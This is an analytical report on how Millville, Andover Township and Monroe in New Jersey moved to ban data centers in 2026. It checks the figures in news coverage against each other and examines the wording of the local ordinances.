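A1 Data Center (2026) announced its plans on April 11 through PR.com, a website that distributes press releases. By then Millville's lawyers had been working on the ban for at least four weeks, and the planning board had received the draft four days earlier, so the announcement cannot have prompted the ban. But A1's website may have been online earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cherry Hill joins a growing list of South Jersey municipalities* reports that the ban came after promotions for a 66-acre "Millville Energy & Data Center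 Campus" circulated online.

Dixon said in a call two days after the vote that the city was being proactive and cautious, and was not responding to any specific proposal. The dates support him on the press release, but he or other commissioners could have seen the earlier advertising. By May, anyone following the debate could have known about A1.

The company promised a 1-gigawatt campus on the site of an abandoned glass factory, in an industrial zone with no homes nearby. Gas turbines on the site would generate electricity, supplemented by wind, solar and geothermal energy, and the campus would send its surplus to the grid. A1 would reuse the factory's smokestacks, pump contaminated water out of the ground and return it clean, and collect rain for cooling in a five-acre pond. It also promised hundreds of well-paid jobs in construction and operations.

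Much of this answered complaints people in the area were already making about Vineland. Jennifer Lleras, A1's spokesperson, said the company had "listened closely to the concerns and priorities of the South Jersey community". Using a contaminated industrial site would have spared farmland, an advantage over Hexa's site in Monroe. But A1 gave no figures for noise, emissions or water use, and did not say it had applied for any environmental permit. It described the turbine fuel only as "cleaner, recycled gas sources".

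The announcement also left out most of what would show that a developer was ready to build. A1 did not name the owner of the land or claim to have bought it. It named no tenant, lender or investor, gave no cost or construction date, and did not mention a request to connect to the grid. It advertised a 100-megawatt substation that could expand to 1 gigawatt, but did not make clear whether the substation already existed. The news reports on the vote do not supply these details, and A1 did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

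Millville normally has paperwork for a project that is under way, as another item on the commission's April 7 agenda shows. CRP Development Urban Renewal had an agreement with the city to buy and redevelop a parcel. That evening the commissioners adjusted the timetable, heard that the sale should close on April 15, and authorized $400,000 in redevelopment bonds. The city had no comparable paperwork from A1 because the company had never submitted a plan.

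A1 had six weeks between the April 7 meeting and the vote to file an application. Under the time-of-application rule, an application filed in that period could have claimed the older zoning, as Hexa was trying to do in Monroe. It is unclear whether Millville's older zoning would have allowed a data center on the glass factory site, so A1 may have had less to gain by filing. Still, a company that controlled the land and had a tenant waiting would have had good reason to try. A1 issued a press release but did not file an application.

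### Where the figures came from

Reporters and campaigners gave the campus several different sizes, and few of the numbers match what the company published.

| Source | Power | Floor area | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Data Center, press release of April 11 | 1 GW | not given | not given |
| A1's website, as WOBM reported it | not given | up to 2.9 million sq ft | 66 acres |
| CRAN's social media post, as Inaganti and Walsh reported it | 1.4 GW | not given | not given |
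| Carmona | 1.4 GW | 2.6 million sq ft | not given |
| Business Insider | 1.4 GW | not given | over 60 acres |

The website's figure of 2.9 million square feet of floor space may just be the area of the land, converted from acres and presented as the size of the campus. The property's 66 acres equal 2,874,960 square feet, which rounds to 2.9 million. A single-story building of that size would have covered the entire site, leaving no room for the substation, the turbines or the five-acre pond. The website did mention multi-story buildings up to 150 feet high, which could have provided that much floor space, but a match this close is more likely to come from a conversion than from an architect's drawing.

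Several reports of the vote gave a figure of 2.6 million square feet, which has no clear source but may have come from Vineland. Vineland's planning board approved 2,647,628 square feet in 2024, according to the Pinelands Preservation Alliance. WOBM gave 2.6 million for Vineland and 2.9 million for Millville in the same article. Someone writing about projects in two neighboring cities could easily have switched the figures.

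The 2.6 million figure could also have come from a writer rounding the property down to 60 acres and converting that to square feet, which gives 2,613,600. Business Insider described the campus as covering over 60 acres. Nobody has confirmed either mistake. The stories by Carmona and by Inaganti and Walsh quote the same statement from Henry, which Inaganti and Walsh attribute to a press release, so both newsrooms may have gotten the floor area from CRAN.

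The figure of 2.6 million square feet, whatever its origin, does not support the claim that Millville's data center was the largest ever proposed in the state, because Vineland's planning board had approved a slightly larger one. A1's campus would have been larger than Vineland's only by the floor area given on the website or by its advertised power, which was several times Vineland's 300 megawatts. Carmona's headline calls it the largest facility proposed, but the article's text says only that it was the largest project blocked. That claim is easier to defend, provided that a campus that was only advertised counts as a project.

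The 1.4-gigawatt power figure did not come from Vineland. Inaganti and Walsh attribute it to CRAN's social media post, while Carmona and Business Insider give no source. It is 40 percent higher than the 1 gigawatt in A1's announcement. CRAN may have taken it from other advertising, since Business Insider attached it to the name "Millville Energy & Data Center Campus", which does not appear in the press release. Shore Local News presented both 2.6 million square feet and 1.4 gigawatts as the developers' plan, and by then readers could not tell that the numbers might have come from different places.

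### What 1.4 gigawatts would mean

A facility running continuously at 1.4 gigawatts would use about 12.3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. New Jersey uses a little over 70 terawatt-hours a year, so this one site would have needed about a sixth as much electricity as the entire state.

Opponents said the campus would use as much electricity as more than a million homes. That is correct if the 1.4-gigawatt figure is accurate. Running constantly at that level, the campus would use 12.3 terawatt-hours a year, enough for about 1.5 million New Jersey households at roughly 8,000 kilowatt-hours each. The Jersey Vindicator, a news site, equates 600 megawatts with 350,000 homes, which would put the campus at only about 820,000 homes. But that ratio implies that each home uses about 15,000 kilowatt-hours a year, nearly twice the New Jersey average.

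The 1.4-gigawatt figure is the weak point of this estimate. At the 1 gigawatt that A1 announced, the yearly total falls to 8.8 terawatt-hours, about an eighth of the state's consumption. The 100-megawatt substation, the only part of the power supply that A1 described as a starting point, could deliver at most 0.9 terawatt-hours a year, or a little over 1 percent of the state's consumption. Even 100 megawatts is a large load, more than the 70 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates Vineland's first building needs in total. All of these yearly totals are upper limits because they assume constant operation at full capacity.

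Carmona reported that the campus would draw its 1.4 gigawatts from the electrical grid, but A1 had advertised a campus that would generate power on site and sell the excess. If the on-site turbines had worked as promised, they would have reduced the strain on the grid, but they would have affected the neighbors more by burning gas and making noise.

The site was also very small for that much power. EdgeCore, a data center developer, plans 1.1 gigawatts on 697 acres in Louisa County, Virginia, according to CommercialSearch's *$17B Data Center Campus Coming to Virginia*. The Carlisle campus advertised in *Pennsylvania Digital 1* would have 1.35 gigawatts on about 700 acres. Both plans come to 2 megawatts per acre or less. A1 would have needed about 15 megawatts per acre to reach 1 gigawatt and 21 to reach 1.4, and the same land would also have had to hold a power plant.

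Floor space would have been less of an obstacle. Vantage Data Centers' *Shackelford County, Texas Data Center Campus Overview* (2025) gives 3.7 million square feet for a 1.4-gigawatt campus, or about 380 watts per square foot. A1's 1 gigawatt in 2.9 million square feet comes to about 345 watts per square foot. Tall buildings could in principle have fit that much floor space in Millville, but A1 published no layout showing how the turbines, cooling equipment and electrical yards would fit around them.

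Carmona also reported, again without citing a source, that the campus would have needed billions of gallons of water a year for cooling. Nobody can check that figure because A1 never released the cooling design, on which water use depends. The company's pond could have met only a small part of that demand, since South Jersey gets about 45 inches of rain a year, or some 80 million gallons over all 66 acres. The campus would have either used far less water than its opponents feared or needed a much larger supply than the rain A1 advertised.

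### What the ban stopped

The vote did not cancel an approval or reject an application, and the city had no plan that established the project's size. It would therefore be a mistake to count 2.6 million square feet or 1.4 gigawatts as blocked construction. Business Insider reported more cautiously that the project was now unlikely to happen. Even that implies the project had some chance before the vote, and A1 had not shown that it had the land, the money, a customer or a grid connection.

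A developer can now build a data center in Millville only if the commissioners repeal the ordinance or the zoning board grants a variance, which makes the glass factory site much harder to market to tenants or investors. Even if A1's campus was only a website meant to attract backers, the commissioners had reason to act before anyone filed an application. Because they did, unlike Monroe, no developer had an application in Millville that the old zoning could protect.

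## Andover Township: a viral meeting and a reversal in three weeks

Andover Township's case falls between Monroe's and Millville's. A developer had talked to officials about building a data center at a former airport, and the township had changed its zoning to allow one, but nobody had filed an application. On May 7, 2026, police forced a speaker to the floor at a public meeting. Videos of the struggle spread online, and the Township Committee, Andover's five-member governing body, banned data centers exactly three weeks after the meeting.

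### The former airport

The site covers about 97 acres at 248 Stickles Pond Road, less than 1,000 feet from Route 206. Newton Airport closed there in 2013 and the land later became a junkyard, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey Town to Ban All Data Centers After Chaotic Meeting*, a republished NJ.com story. Most of the site was still undeveloped in 2026. It brought in about $29,000 a year in property tax because it had a farmland assessment, which taxes land by its value for farming.

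The township had already approved a warehouse on the site in 2024. Government Technology puts its size at 660,000 square feet, while New Jersey 101.5 (2026) gives 650,000, with 130 loading bays. Mayor Thomas Walsh Jr. said the land could also have gone to multifamily housing. Stopping a data center would not by itself keep this land rural, although opponents wrote in Action Network's *Stop the Andover Data Center*, an online campaign letter, that they wanted to preserve the community's rural character.

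Walsh told The Township Journal, a local newspaper, that National Land Developers had raised the possibility of a data center with the township and that officials were interested. He told NJ.com that a developer had approached the township after the warehouse approval. The Township Journal's *Developer sues Andover over data center ban* (2026) dates the company's interest in a data center there to 2022. Both accounts could be right, since a developer may study a site for years before approaching the town.

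Walsh said the company in line to build the data center was New York Digital Investment Group (NYDIG), a financial firm that specializes in bitcoin. State records show that a company called Andover HPC Development registered to do business in New Jersey in December 2025 and gave the site as its address. Its stated purpose is to develop data centers for high-performance computing, which includes AI. Andover's residents therefore had company names to investigate, unlike Monroe's, but they had no design from which to estimate the building's power or water use.

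Walsh said no formal plans existed, and Government Technology confirmed in May that the land use board had received no site plan or application for a data center. Reports on the lawsuit that National Land Developers filed in July do not mention an application either. The township had approved only zoning changes, although InsiderNJ's *AI Data Center Sparks Sussex Collision* described the proposal as "gliding to approval".

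### Three votes on the zoning

The airport site is part of an 812-acre tract that Andover had been trying to develop for years. In September 2021 the township designated the tract, which comprises 43 tax lots along Route 206 and Stickles Pond Road, as an area in need of redevelopment. It adopted a redevelopment plan in 2022 and turned the plan into a regular zone, the Route 206 Economic Development Zone, in 2024.

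Andover Township's *Ordinance No. 2025-15* (2025) made data centers a permitted use there. The committee introduced it on August 7, 2025, and adopted it on September 18. The ordinance added "Data center" to an alphabetical list, between commercial recreation and fast-food establishments, and allowed accompanying electrical substations. It set no limits of its own on a data center's noise, water use or power demand.

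Walsh later answered complaints about secrecy by pointing out, correctly, that officials had acted at public meetings. People could attend the September hearing in person or on Zoom. But the ordinance's title referred only to amending "the Route 206 ECD Zone", and the adoption notice repeated the title without mentioning data centers. Monroe's agenda for its own zoning change, six months earlier, had been just as uninformative. In both towns, residents had to read the ordinance itself to find out what was changing.

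An April 2026 vote to allow taller data centers set off the protest. Andover Township had limited buildings in the zone to three stories or 50 feet. The committee set the limit for data centers at two stories or 65 feet, according to WRNJ Radio's *Developer files lawsuit challenging Andover Township data center ordinance* (2026). Hundreds of residents packed the meeting, but the committee passed the change anyway.

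Opponents wrote in their letter that the April decision "would allow data centers", although the zone had already allowed them for seven months. The mistake suggests that the September vote had received little attention. The main fears expressed in the letter were heavy energy demand, diesel backup generators, noise and traffic.

Residents and their lawyers also suspected that the township was writing the rules for one developer, according to *New Jersey Man Arrested at Town Meeting After Confronting Officials* (Tahleel, 2026). In April one lawyer sent a legal notice giving the township until May 7 to repeal its ordinance or face a lawsuit. Walsh denied any "deals or agreements with any developers". The data center rules covered the whole zone, which is some evidence against the suspicion. But Walsh openly said that officials had discussed this site with a particular developer, and the committee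 raised the height limit by 15 feet four months after a data center company had registered there. This falls well short of proving a secret deal, but residents had reason to ask whether the increase was meant for a particular developer.

In the third vote, on May 7, the committee introduced an ordinance that would have set additional standards for data centers in the zone. It never reached a final vote. Stopping only that ordinance would have left data centers a permitted use with fewer rules, so opponents had to get the committee to undo the September decision, as Monroe's council had undone its 2025 amendment.

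### Five million dollars a year

Walsh's case for the data center was mainly about money. He told NJ.com that it could bring the township between $4.5 million and $5.2 million a year through a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT). That is between 39 and 46 percent of the township's $11.4 million annual budget, though Government Technology describes it as nearly a third. The township has about 6,000 residents, so $5 million a year would be more than $800 per resident.

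Walsh later told The Township Journal that the township had discussed about $5 million a year over 30 years, or $150 million in all. That total is best treated as an upper estimate because it assumes the highest yearly payment would last all 30 years. In their joint statement on May 9, he and Deputy Mayor Krista Gilchrist had given $5 million as the yearly maximum and had vouched for it only in the early years, according to New Jersey 101.5. The figures came from conversations, not an agreement, and nobody had designed the building.

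The $29,000 that the land was producing is also a poor baseline, because the approved warehouse would have brought in far more than farmland. The township's gain from a data center would have been the difference in revenue between the two buildings. Walsh did not say how much the warehouse would have brought in.

In New Jersey, the municipality keeps most of a PILOT, while schools normally get the largest share of ordinary property taxes. Walsh said Andover could have set aside $500,000 a year from the payment for the school district's capital fund. That was far more than the district's share of $29,000, but only a tenth of the PILOT. CRAN's director, Ben Dziobek, accused Andover of planning "massive tax breaks" for a $20 billion company while its schools were underfunded. A PILOT can raise a town's revenue and still cost the owner much less than full taxation. The size of any discount in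 Andover would have depended on the value of the building and the terms of the agreement, neither of which existed.

Officials also argued that a data center would be a "less intensive development" than the warehouse already approved, and they pointed to data centers already operating in Mahwah, West Windsor and Edison. Monroe's officials had made the same comparison in 2025, citing truck traffic. The argument was plausible for trucks, since a warehouse with 130 loading bays would generate a lot of traffic, but it did not address opponents' objections to the electricity, generators and noise. Walsh acknowledged public concern about power, water and pollution, according to New Jersey 101.5 (2026).

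### The meeting in the barn

The committee met on Thursday, May 7, at the Hillside Barn, a township venue large enough for a crowd. The Sussex Visibility Brigade, a local advocacy group, held a cookout with an information session the same day. About 300 people came to the two events.

One speaker was a man from Butler, a borough in neighboring Morris County. Police Chief Eric Danielson told The Township Journal that the man had used his three minutes and came back for a second turn when another audience member offered him theirs. Officials first refused, then let him speak. MEXC's *Trump's national AI push again meets local fury* (2026), a news story reposted by a cryptocurrency exchange, quotes the local news site Patch on what he said. He accused either the township or the developer of lying and told the committee that its constituents wanted "an outright ban on data centers", and the crowd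 applauded.

He ended with profanity aimed at the committee, and police ordered him out. Accounts of what happened next differ. Danielson said the man ignored repeated requests to come outside and braced his feet against the door frame when two officers began to escort him, and that an officer then used a "tactical takedown". Queally (2026), in *Andover plans ban on AI data centers after tense meeting*, reported for News 12 that Walsh said the man swore all the way to the back of the room and kicked one of the officers, who then took him to the floor in a bear hug. Danielson did not mention a kick that hit an officer in his statement to the newspaper.

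Birdie Green, a co-founder of the Sussex Visibility Brigade, said police had thrown the man to the ground "for exercising his First Amendment rights". She acknowledged that he had used coarse language but said he had not physically threatened anyone. Several people filmed the struggle. According to New Jersey 101.5, the videos show him tussling with two officers near an open exit door before one pushes him to the ground. The other officer was the mayor's son, who took off his name tag and waved it at a phone recording him.

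The videos support the police claim that the man resisted at the door. They show less clearly whether the officers needed to use that much force against someone who was a few steps from leaving, or whether the committee should have had him removed for swearing at the end of his turn. Walsh said the officers had shown "great restraint all night". His position was awkward because he was defending his son's conduct as well as the department's.

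Many people read online that police had arrested the man. Danielson said that as of Monday, May 11, police had neither arrested nor charged him, and that an investigation was continuing. The Township Journal (2026) mentioned no charge in its report on the final vote on the ban or in its July story on the lawsuit. The result of the investigation is unclear.

### How the clash spread

On May 8, Dziobek posted a video from the barn on X and claimed, in capital letters, that there had been an arrest. Tahleel repeated the claim the same day in an article for the entertainment site The Nerd Stash, adding that someone had ended the evening in handcuffs. The article quotes a man in a plaid shirt who asked the committee how much it was being paid. Its headline presents him as the person arrested, but its photo caption describes him speaking moments before the arrest of "a community member", so the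 person arrested may have been someone else.

The video turned a dispute about the height of buildings near Route 206 into a national story within a week. The version of the story that MEXC reposted presented the Andover proposal as part of a wave of development accelerating under Stargate, a national AI infrastructure venture that President Trump had promoted. Walsh had named NYDIG as the likely builder and had not mentioned Stargate. Common Dreams, a national progressive news site, linked the clash to a bill in Congress for a nationwide moratorium on AI data centers.

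Walsh complained to News 12 that the video did not show the whole encounter. The clip of the struggle did omit the requests for the man to leave, but it also omitted his remarks, which the audience had liked.

### From May 9 to May 28

On the evening of Saturday, May 9, Walsh and Gilchrist announced in a video statement that the committee would consider a ban. Walsh said that "no project, no money is worth tearing a town at its seams" and that members of his family had received death threats. Gilchrist said the police were being wrongly vilified.

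The agenda for a special meeting on Tuesday, May 12, listed one measure to repeal the data center use and the extra height, and another to prohibit data centers throughout the township. Walsh told The Township Journal the day before the meeting that they might be "rolled into one ordinance". The committee introduced the combined measure, Ordinance 2026-13, at the barn on Tuesday evening.

This was simpler than Monroe's two separate ordinances but riskier, because a court that invalidated all of Ordinance 2026-13 would also undo the repeal and make data centers a permitted use at the airport again.

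The Land Use Board then had to review whether the ban was consistent with the township's master plan. Township Administrator Patricia Bussow explained the timetable in The Township Journal's *Andover, Hardyston move toward banning data centers* (2026). If the board found the ban consistent, the committee could adopt it on May 28. If not, the committee could still override the board by resolution, but it would have to wait for a 35-day review period to end, which would delay adoption by three weeks, to the June 18 meeting.

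On May 19, a week after the introduction, the board found the ordinance consistent. Fred Semrau, the township attorney, had said on May 12 that the schedule left only 16 days between introduction and adoption, while a consistency review usually takes 30 to 45. National Land Developers later attacked this speed in its lawsuit. The schedule also gave the company less time to file an application under the old zoning, as Hexa had done during a similar interval in Monroe. National Land Developers apparently did not file one. According to the township's later court filing, the company's agreement to buy the site had lapsed before it sued. If the purchase was already in doubt in May, that would help explain why the company did not apply.

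The committee adopted the ban unanimously on May 28. Dziobek posted a video of residents standing and applauding in a packed room, and the post drew nearly 700,000 views. Tahleel (2026), in *New Jersey Township Enacts Full Data Center Ban After Community Pushback*, quotes the post's announcement that Andover "cancels data center project and passes complete ban". The township did pass a complete ban, but the claim that it canceled a project was overstated, because the committee had no application to reject or approval to revoke.

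This video is easy to confuse with the one from May 7, since Dziobek posted both and each shows a crowd at a meeting about data centers. Only the earlier video could have affected the decision, because the ban had already passed when the applause went viral.

One commenter on the second video wrote that the town had lost a lot of jobs, and another asked what residents had accomplished besides raising their own property taxes. The tax complaint was a little unfair, since Andover had lost a possible source of revenue and had not raised anyone's bill. But the township had given up the chance of a payment worth more than a third of its budget, and few of the people celebrating online would ever pay taxes there.

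### Why the committee gave way

Walsh told The Township Journal that the heated people at the meeting were "pretty much from out of town", though he estimated that 60 percent of those attending lived in Andover. The man police removed was from Butler, and CRAN, whose deputy director testified that night, campaigns across the state. If Walsh's estimate applied to the whole crowd of 300, about 180 residents attended that Thursday evening, or 3 percent of the township's population.

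He also said that many people had supported the data center. Nobody held a referendum or published a poll, so there is no good way to check. Public meetings attract people who are upset, and residents who would have welcomed lower taxes had little reason to attend. The committee knew how strongly its opponents felt but knew much less about how many residents agreed with them.

The Sussex Visibility Brigade denied that officials had acted out of concern for unity. "Make no mistake: we dragged them to this decision", it wrote on Facebook the day after the announcement. The group complained that officials had lectured residents like children, and that neither Walsh nor Gilchrist had admitted a mistake or promised to be more open. It planned a victory potluck before the May 12 meeting, but told supporters to attend the meeting too and make sure the committee went through with the repeal.

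The sequence of votes supports the Brigade's claim about pressure, but it suggests that the crowd alone was not enough. The committee raised the height limit in April in front of hundreds of people, and it introduced the additional standards on May 7 despite another large crowd. Two days later it gave up the whole idea. The main developments in between were the video, the reaction to it and the threats to Walsh's family. The deadline in the lawyer's notice had also passed, and the Brigade guessed that the "impending lawsuit" had played a part. If so, the committee avoided a suit by residents, but the developer then sued it.

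Opponents had stated their strategy openly in a second campaign letter, Action Network's *Cancel Andover Data Center Project!*, which cited New Brunswick as proof that residents could undo a project "when the political cost becomes too high". Walsh's explanation in August was similar. He told Hayes (2026), in *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*, that he had been "naive" about how residents would react, and that "all the money in the world isn't worth the divisiveness". He did not say he now believed a data center would drain the wells or keep people awake. Unlike Monroe's Valentine, who changed his mind about data centers, Walsh seems to have changed his mind mostly about whether the project was worth the conflict. Avoiding conflict is a respectable reason for a politician to drop a project, but a less obvious one for a zoning law, which is supposed to serve a land-use purpose.

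Even with the ban, the neighbors may get truck traffic from a warehouse. The site's owner, a Florida company, intends to build the one that the Land Use Board approved, according to a letter from its lawyer quoted in InsiderNJ's *A Rocky Date with Data in Andover*.

### The November election

The dispute carried over into the campaign for the township election on November 3, 2026. Three of the committee's five seats were on the ballot, one of them for an unexpired term, and Walsh was among the Republicans defending them. Cynthia Chase ran for a full term under the banner "Our Town First", and Nicole Guerrieri ran as a Democrat for the unexpired one. The two campaigned together and advertised a September 13 fundraiser on the Stop Andover NJ Data Center Facebook page. InsiderNJ took this as a clear sign of their strategy.

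By then, neither party in the county was defending data centers. Zoe Heath, who chairs the Sussex County Democratic Committee, accused local Republicans of lobbying for them wherever land was available. Joseph LaBarbera, her Republican counterpart, denied that he or his party's leadership had ever done so and asked for an apology.

The challengers had a harder case to make than they would have had in April. The committee had already voted unanimously to ban data centers and was paying to defend the ban in court, so voters who opposed the airport project could get the same policy from either side. The challengers' remaining complaint was that officials had changed the zoning without properly telling anyone and then treated the objectors badly. Chase and Guerrieri were also contesting only two seats, too few for a majority on their own.

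It is unclear how much the issue affected the result. Before the vote, InsiderNJ asked whether the "clumsy" handling of the data center would hurt the Republicans, while noting that Sussex County is very Republican. A Republican win would be weak evidence that voters had forgiven the committee, because the party usually wins there. A defeat for Walsh would be stronger evidence that the issue mattered.

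## What the three ordinances prohibit

Monroe's ban runs to several pages and includes penalties for anyone who even applies to build a data center. Millville's and Andover's ordinances appear to be simpler, but some of their terms are uncertain because news reports quote or summarize them without reproducing the full text.

### Monroe's two ordinances

Monroe's O:20-2026 repeals the 2025 amendment and covers only the Hexa Builders site, which is three lots on the township's tax map. It removes data centers and their supporting equipment from the site's redevelopment plan. In the preamble, the township said that uses on the site should be compatible with the "character, scale, and intensity" of the homes nearby. The same reasoning would count against the two approved warehouses, which are as large as the data centers and would bring more trucks.

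The townwide ban, O:25-2026, adds a section to the township code. It applies to every zoning district, redevelopment area and rehabilitation area, including any that the council creates later. It also bars reading a redevelopment plan or site plan approval as permitting a data center. A future council could repeal the ban, but if it only added data centers to a single plan, as the council did in 2025, that plan would conflict with the township code.

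### What counts as a data center

The definition of a data center in Monroe Township's ban begins with a passage copied from the Pinelands Preservation Alliance's model ordinance. It covers any facility "used primarily for the storage, management, and processing of digital or electronic data". The definition has no minimum size or power demand, so the ban applies to a small building full of rented servers as well as a hyperscale campus. The word "primarily" excludes most offices, schools and hospitals, which use computers mainly to support other work.

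Monroe added a second paragraph that calls for a broad reading of the term. It names hyperscale, colocation and cloud facilities, cryptocurrency mining and AI processing, and covers other dense computing uses whatever their owners call them. It also says these facilities generally have large buildings and run almost continuously. The owner of a small server building might therefore argue that the council meant to ban only large ones. That argument looks weak, because the first part of the definition sets no minimum size and the second part is meant to broaden it.

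The model has no exemption for ordinary server rooms, but Monroe added one for rooms that are secondary to a building's main use, giving hospitals, schools and manufacturing as examples. A server room may take up 2 percent of the building's gross floor area or 2,000 square feet, whichever is less. A 50,000-square-foot clinic may have a server room of up to 1,000 square feet, and a 500,000-square-foot hospital may have one of up to 2,000.

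The 2,000-square-foot cap applies to any building larger than 100,000 square feet. It would prevent Hexa from using the exemption to turn much of a warehouse into a data center. The larger of its two approved buildings is about 1.1 million square feet, so an exempt server room could occupy less than 0.2 percent of the floor. The exemption does not limit power, but the cap on floor area limits it indirectly. ANJEC's *AI Data Centers* treats 5 megawatts per 10,000 square feet as dense enough to make a facility hyperscale. At that density, a 2,000-square-foot room would draw 1 megawatt.

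The ordinance does not specify what happens if a server room is too large for the exemption. A hospital with 3,000 square feet of servers is still primarily a hospital, so the building as a whole would not meet the definition. But a zoning officer could treat the room as a separate facility used primarily for data, and the exemption would not apply. Rooms that were lawful before the ban should be safe, because New Jersey law normally allows an existing use to continue after zoning changes, so the uncertainty matters more to an institution planning a new building.

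### Other names and related uses

Monroe also prohibits any use that is "substantially similar to, functionally equivalent to, or reasonably identifiable as" a data center. This wording is aimed at a developer who calls a computer hall a technology park or a digital warehouse. Mannington Township (2026), in Salem County, dealt with the same concern in the preamble to its ban, which states that the township's existing categories, such as public utilities, office buildings and warehouses, do not include data centers.

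Monroe's general wording covers data centers under any new name, but it leaves more to the zoning officer's judgment. For example, a telephone company's switching center houses network equipment, runs day and night and needs backup power. Whether it is functionally equivalent to a data center depends on how much weight the officer gives its purpose. The ordinance exempts server rooms but not telecommunications buildings.

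The ban extends to "any and all uses related to" data centers, another phrase from the model. The phrase clearly includes a substation or generators on a data center's own property. It might also include a power plant in Monroe that supplied a data center in another town, because the ordinance does not define "related".

### Earlier approvals and new applications

Under the clause on preexisting approvals, an earlier permit or site plan approval gives no right to establish a data center unless the approved use was already operating when the ban took effect. Monroe had never approved a data center, so the council was probably thinking of Hexa's two warehouses. The planning board had approved them while the redevelopment plan still allowed data centers, and Hexa might have argued that it could put one inside an approved building. The clause rules out that argument without taking away the right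 to build the warehouses.

Read literally, the clause would also apply to a developer with an approved, half-built data center, because the center would not yet be operating. But the clause does not mention pending applications, so it does not directly resolve Hexa's claim that the earlier zoning governs its April 8 application.

Monroe's ordinance adds enforcement provisions, which the model lacks. They make it a violation to build, expand or operate a data center in the township, or to "apply for, obtain, or act under" any approval for one. The ban does not expressly abolish use variances, but on a plain reading, an owner could commit a violation by applying for one. Because the provision ends with the words "in violation of this section", the owner might answer that an application allowed by state law is not a violation. The township could have avoided the problem by penalizing only construction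 and operation.

This provision was important for Hexa because the planning board found its application incomplete on May 12, and the ban took effect on May 13. Developers commonly respond to such a finding by supplying what is missing or filing again, but the ban's wording would have covered a new application for the same building.

Another provision prohibits describing a project in a way intended to evade the ban. This addresses the residents' fear that a warehouse would become a data center. But it would be hard to enforce against a developer who filed for a warehouse and later claimed to have changed plans, because the township would have to prove what the developer intended at the start.

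An official who finds a violation must first send a written notice allowing up to ten days to correct the violation. An applicant could presumably comply by withdrawing the application. Once the correction period ends, the township may issue a summons, impose fines, seek a court order or revoke permits, and each further day of violation counts as a separate offense. The ordinance sets no fine of its own and refers to the penalties in the township code.

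### Monroe's stated reasons

Monroe copied the model's definition but few of its reasons. The Alliance's preamble cites water use of 3 to 5 million gallons a day, power demand of 300 megawatts and an increase of more than 20 percent in consumers' energy costs. Monroe's preamble instead cites the buildings' size, their possible noise, the equipment around them and their poor fit with nearby farms and homes. It adds that data centers can occupy a lot of land and offer little opportunity for "adaptive reuse", or conversion to another purpose. It does not mention the water supply or electricity bills.

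The council also acknowledged that new technology might reduce some of these effects. The mayor wanted a ban that would survive in court, and the cautious preamble suits that aim. Claims about building size and neighboring uses are easier to defend as zoning than a claim about statewide electricity prices. But the ordinance does not mention that people concerned about water and power had packed the municipal building.

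### The standards Monroe dropped

The Monroe Township draft for the Hexa site, which officials removed from the agenda on March 11, had detailed rules on distance, noise and cooling, but most of them solved only part of the problem.

A data center would have needed at least 20 acres and 1,500 feet of frontage, with a front yard of 150 feet and a rear yard of 500 feet. In practice, it would have needed more than 20 acres, because a rectangular 20-acre lot with that frontage is only about 581 feet deep and the two yards alone take up 650 feet. A building 300 feet deep would have required about 33 acres. These requirements would not have been much of an obstacle for Hexa, whose redevelopment area covers 159 acres.

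The draft required a deep rear yard between the main building and any homes behind it, but it allowed accessory structures outside the front yard to be as close as 150 feet to any lot line. Generators and cooling equipment, often the loudest parts of a data center, could therefore have stood 350 feet closer to the neighbors than the main building. The draft also required a 150-foot strip of forest or landscaping beside homes, which the developer could reduce to 100 feet by adding a sound wall.

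The draft limited noise at a neighboring home's property line to 65 decibels from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. and 50 decibels overnight. That 15-decibel drop cut the permitted sound energy to about one-thirtieth of the daytime level. New Jersey's general noise rules already set the same two limits for industrial sites, but their nighttime limit begins at 10 p.m. The draft's main additions were the lower limit from 8 to 10 p.m. and sound studies before construction, six months after opening and then annually for five years.

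Both limits used A-weighted decibels, which approximate human hearing by giving less weight to low frequencies. A low, steady hum can therefore bother people even when the reading is within the limit. The draft also lifted the limits during power outages, for two hours afterward, and during routine generator tests between 9 a.m. and 8 p.m. It included a question about how often the operator would test the generators but did not restrict the number of tests.

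Closed-loop cooling without continuous groundwater withdrawal would have addressed the fear that a data center's own wells would drain the aquifer. But the draft's definition of a closed loop allowed some evaporation, and no rule capped total water use or stopped the operator from buying water from a utility. Hexa would have had to report its expected water use for each month and for the busiest day, and show that the utility had enough capacity. Those figures would have given the planning board firmer information than the claims Councilman Valentine had heard from both sides.

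The strictest provision was a moratorium on data centers that relied on the public grid, to last until the state or federal government regulated their power sources. Data centers that generated their own power were exempt. The provision would have reduced strain on the grid, but the exemption gave developers a reason to put a power plant near homes. The draft prohibited smoke, odors and steam perceptible at the property line, and required emissions calculations and proof of state certification for the generators. A test based on perception would miss nitrogen oxides and fine particles, two of the pollutants on ANJEC's list, at levels too low to see or smell.

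The exemption was also unclear. It required a data center to be independent of the grid but also allowed "behind-the-meter" power, which is generated on the customer's side of the electric meter and can be used by a customer still connected to the grid. The Jersey Vindicator reported that Hexa offered to abide by the standards. If Hexa meant this version, it was agreeing either to generate most of its own electricity or to wait for new regulations.

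The draft exempted server rooms of up to 10,000 square feet from the moratorium, five times the maximum in the eventual ban. It also called for studies of traffic, vibration and views, and an emergency plan acceptable to the fire department. It prohibited vibration perceptible beyond the property line, but many of the other studies would have informed the board without setting limits for the project.

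The council could have adopted the standards as a fallback in case a court ever allowed a data center on the site. Because it dropped them, the planning board would have no special limits on cooling, noise or distance to apply if Hexa won the right to have its application judged by the 2025 rules. The board would have to rely on the redevelopment plan's general requirements and the township's ordinary noise ordinance.

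### Millville's definitions

WOBM reports that Millville's ordinance defines warehouses, fulfillment centers and telecommunications facilities so that a developer cannot present a data center as one of them. The station does not quote the definitions, but if a warehouse is defined as a building for storing physical goods, a hall of computers is not a warehouse, even though it stores data. Similarly, a fulfillment center would have to handle customers' orders for goods, and a telecommunications facility would have to carry communications, with computing at most a supporting activity.

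Monroe widened the prohibited category, while Millville defined the permitted ones more precisely. Millville's method gives a zoning officer a clearer test, but its definitions also apply to ordinary businesses. If telecommunications is defined too broadly, the ordinance could allow the computer halls that the city wants to keep out. If it is defined too narrowly, the ordinance could exclude equipment that a phone company needs.

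WOBM describes Millville's ordinance as amending the city's master plan. It more likely amended the zoning code, because in New Jersey the planning board adopts the master plan, and Millville's board had only reviewed the ban for consistency with that plan.

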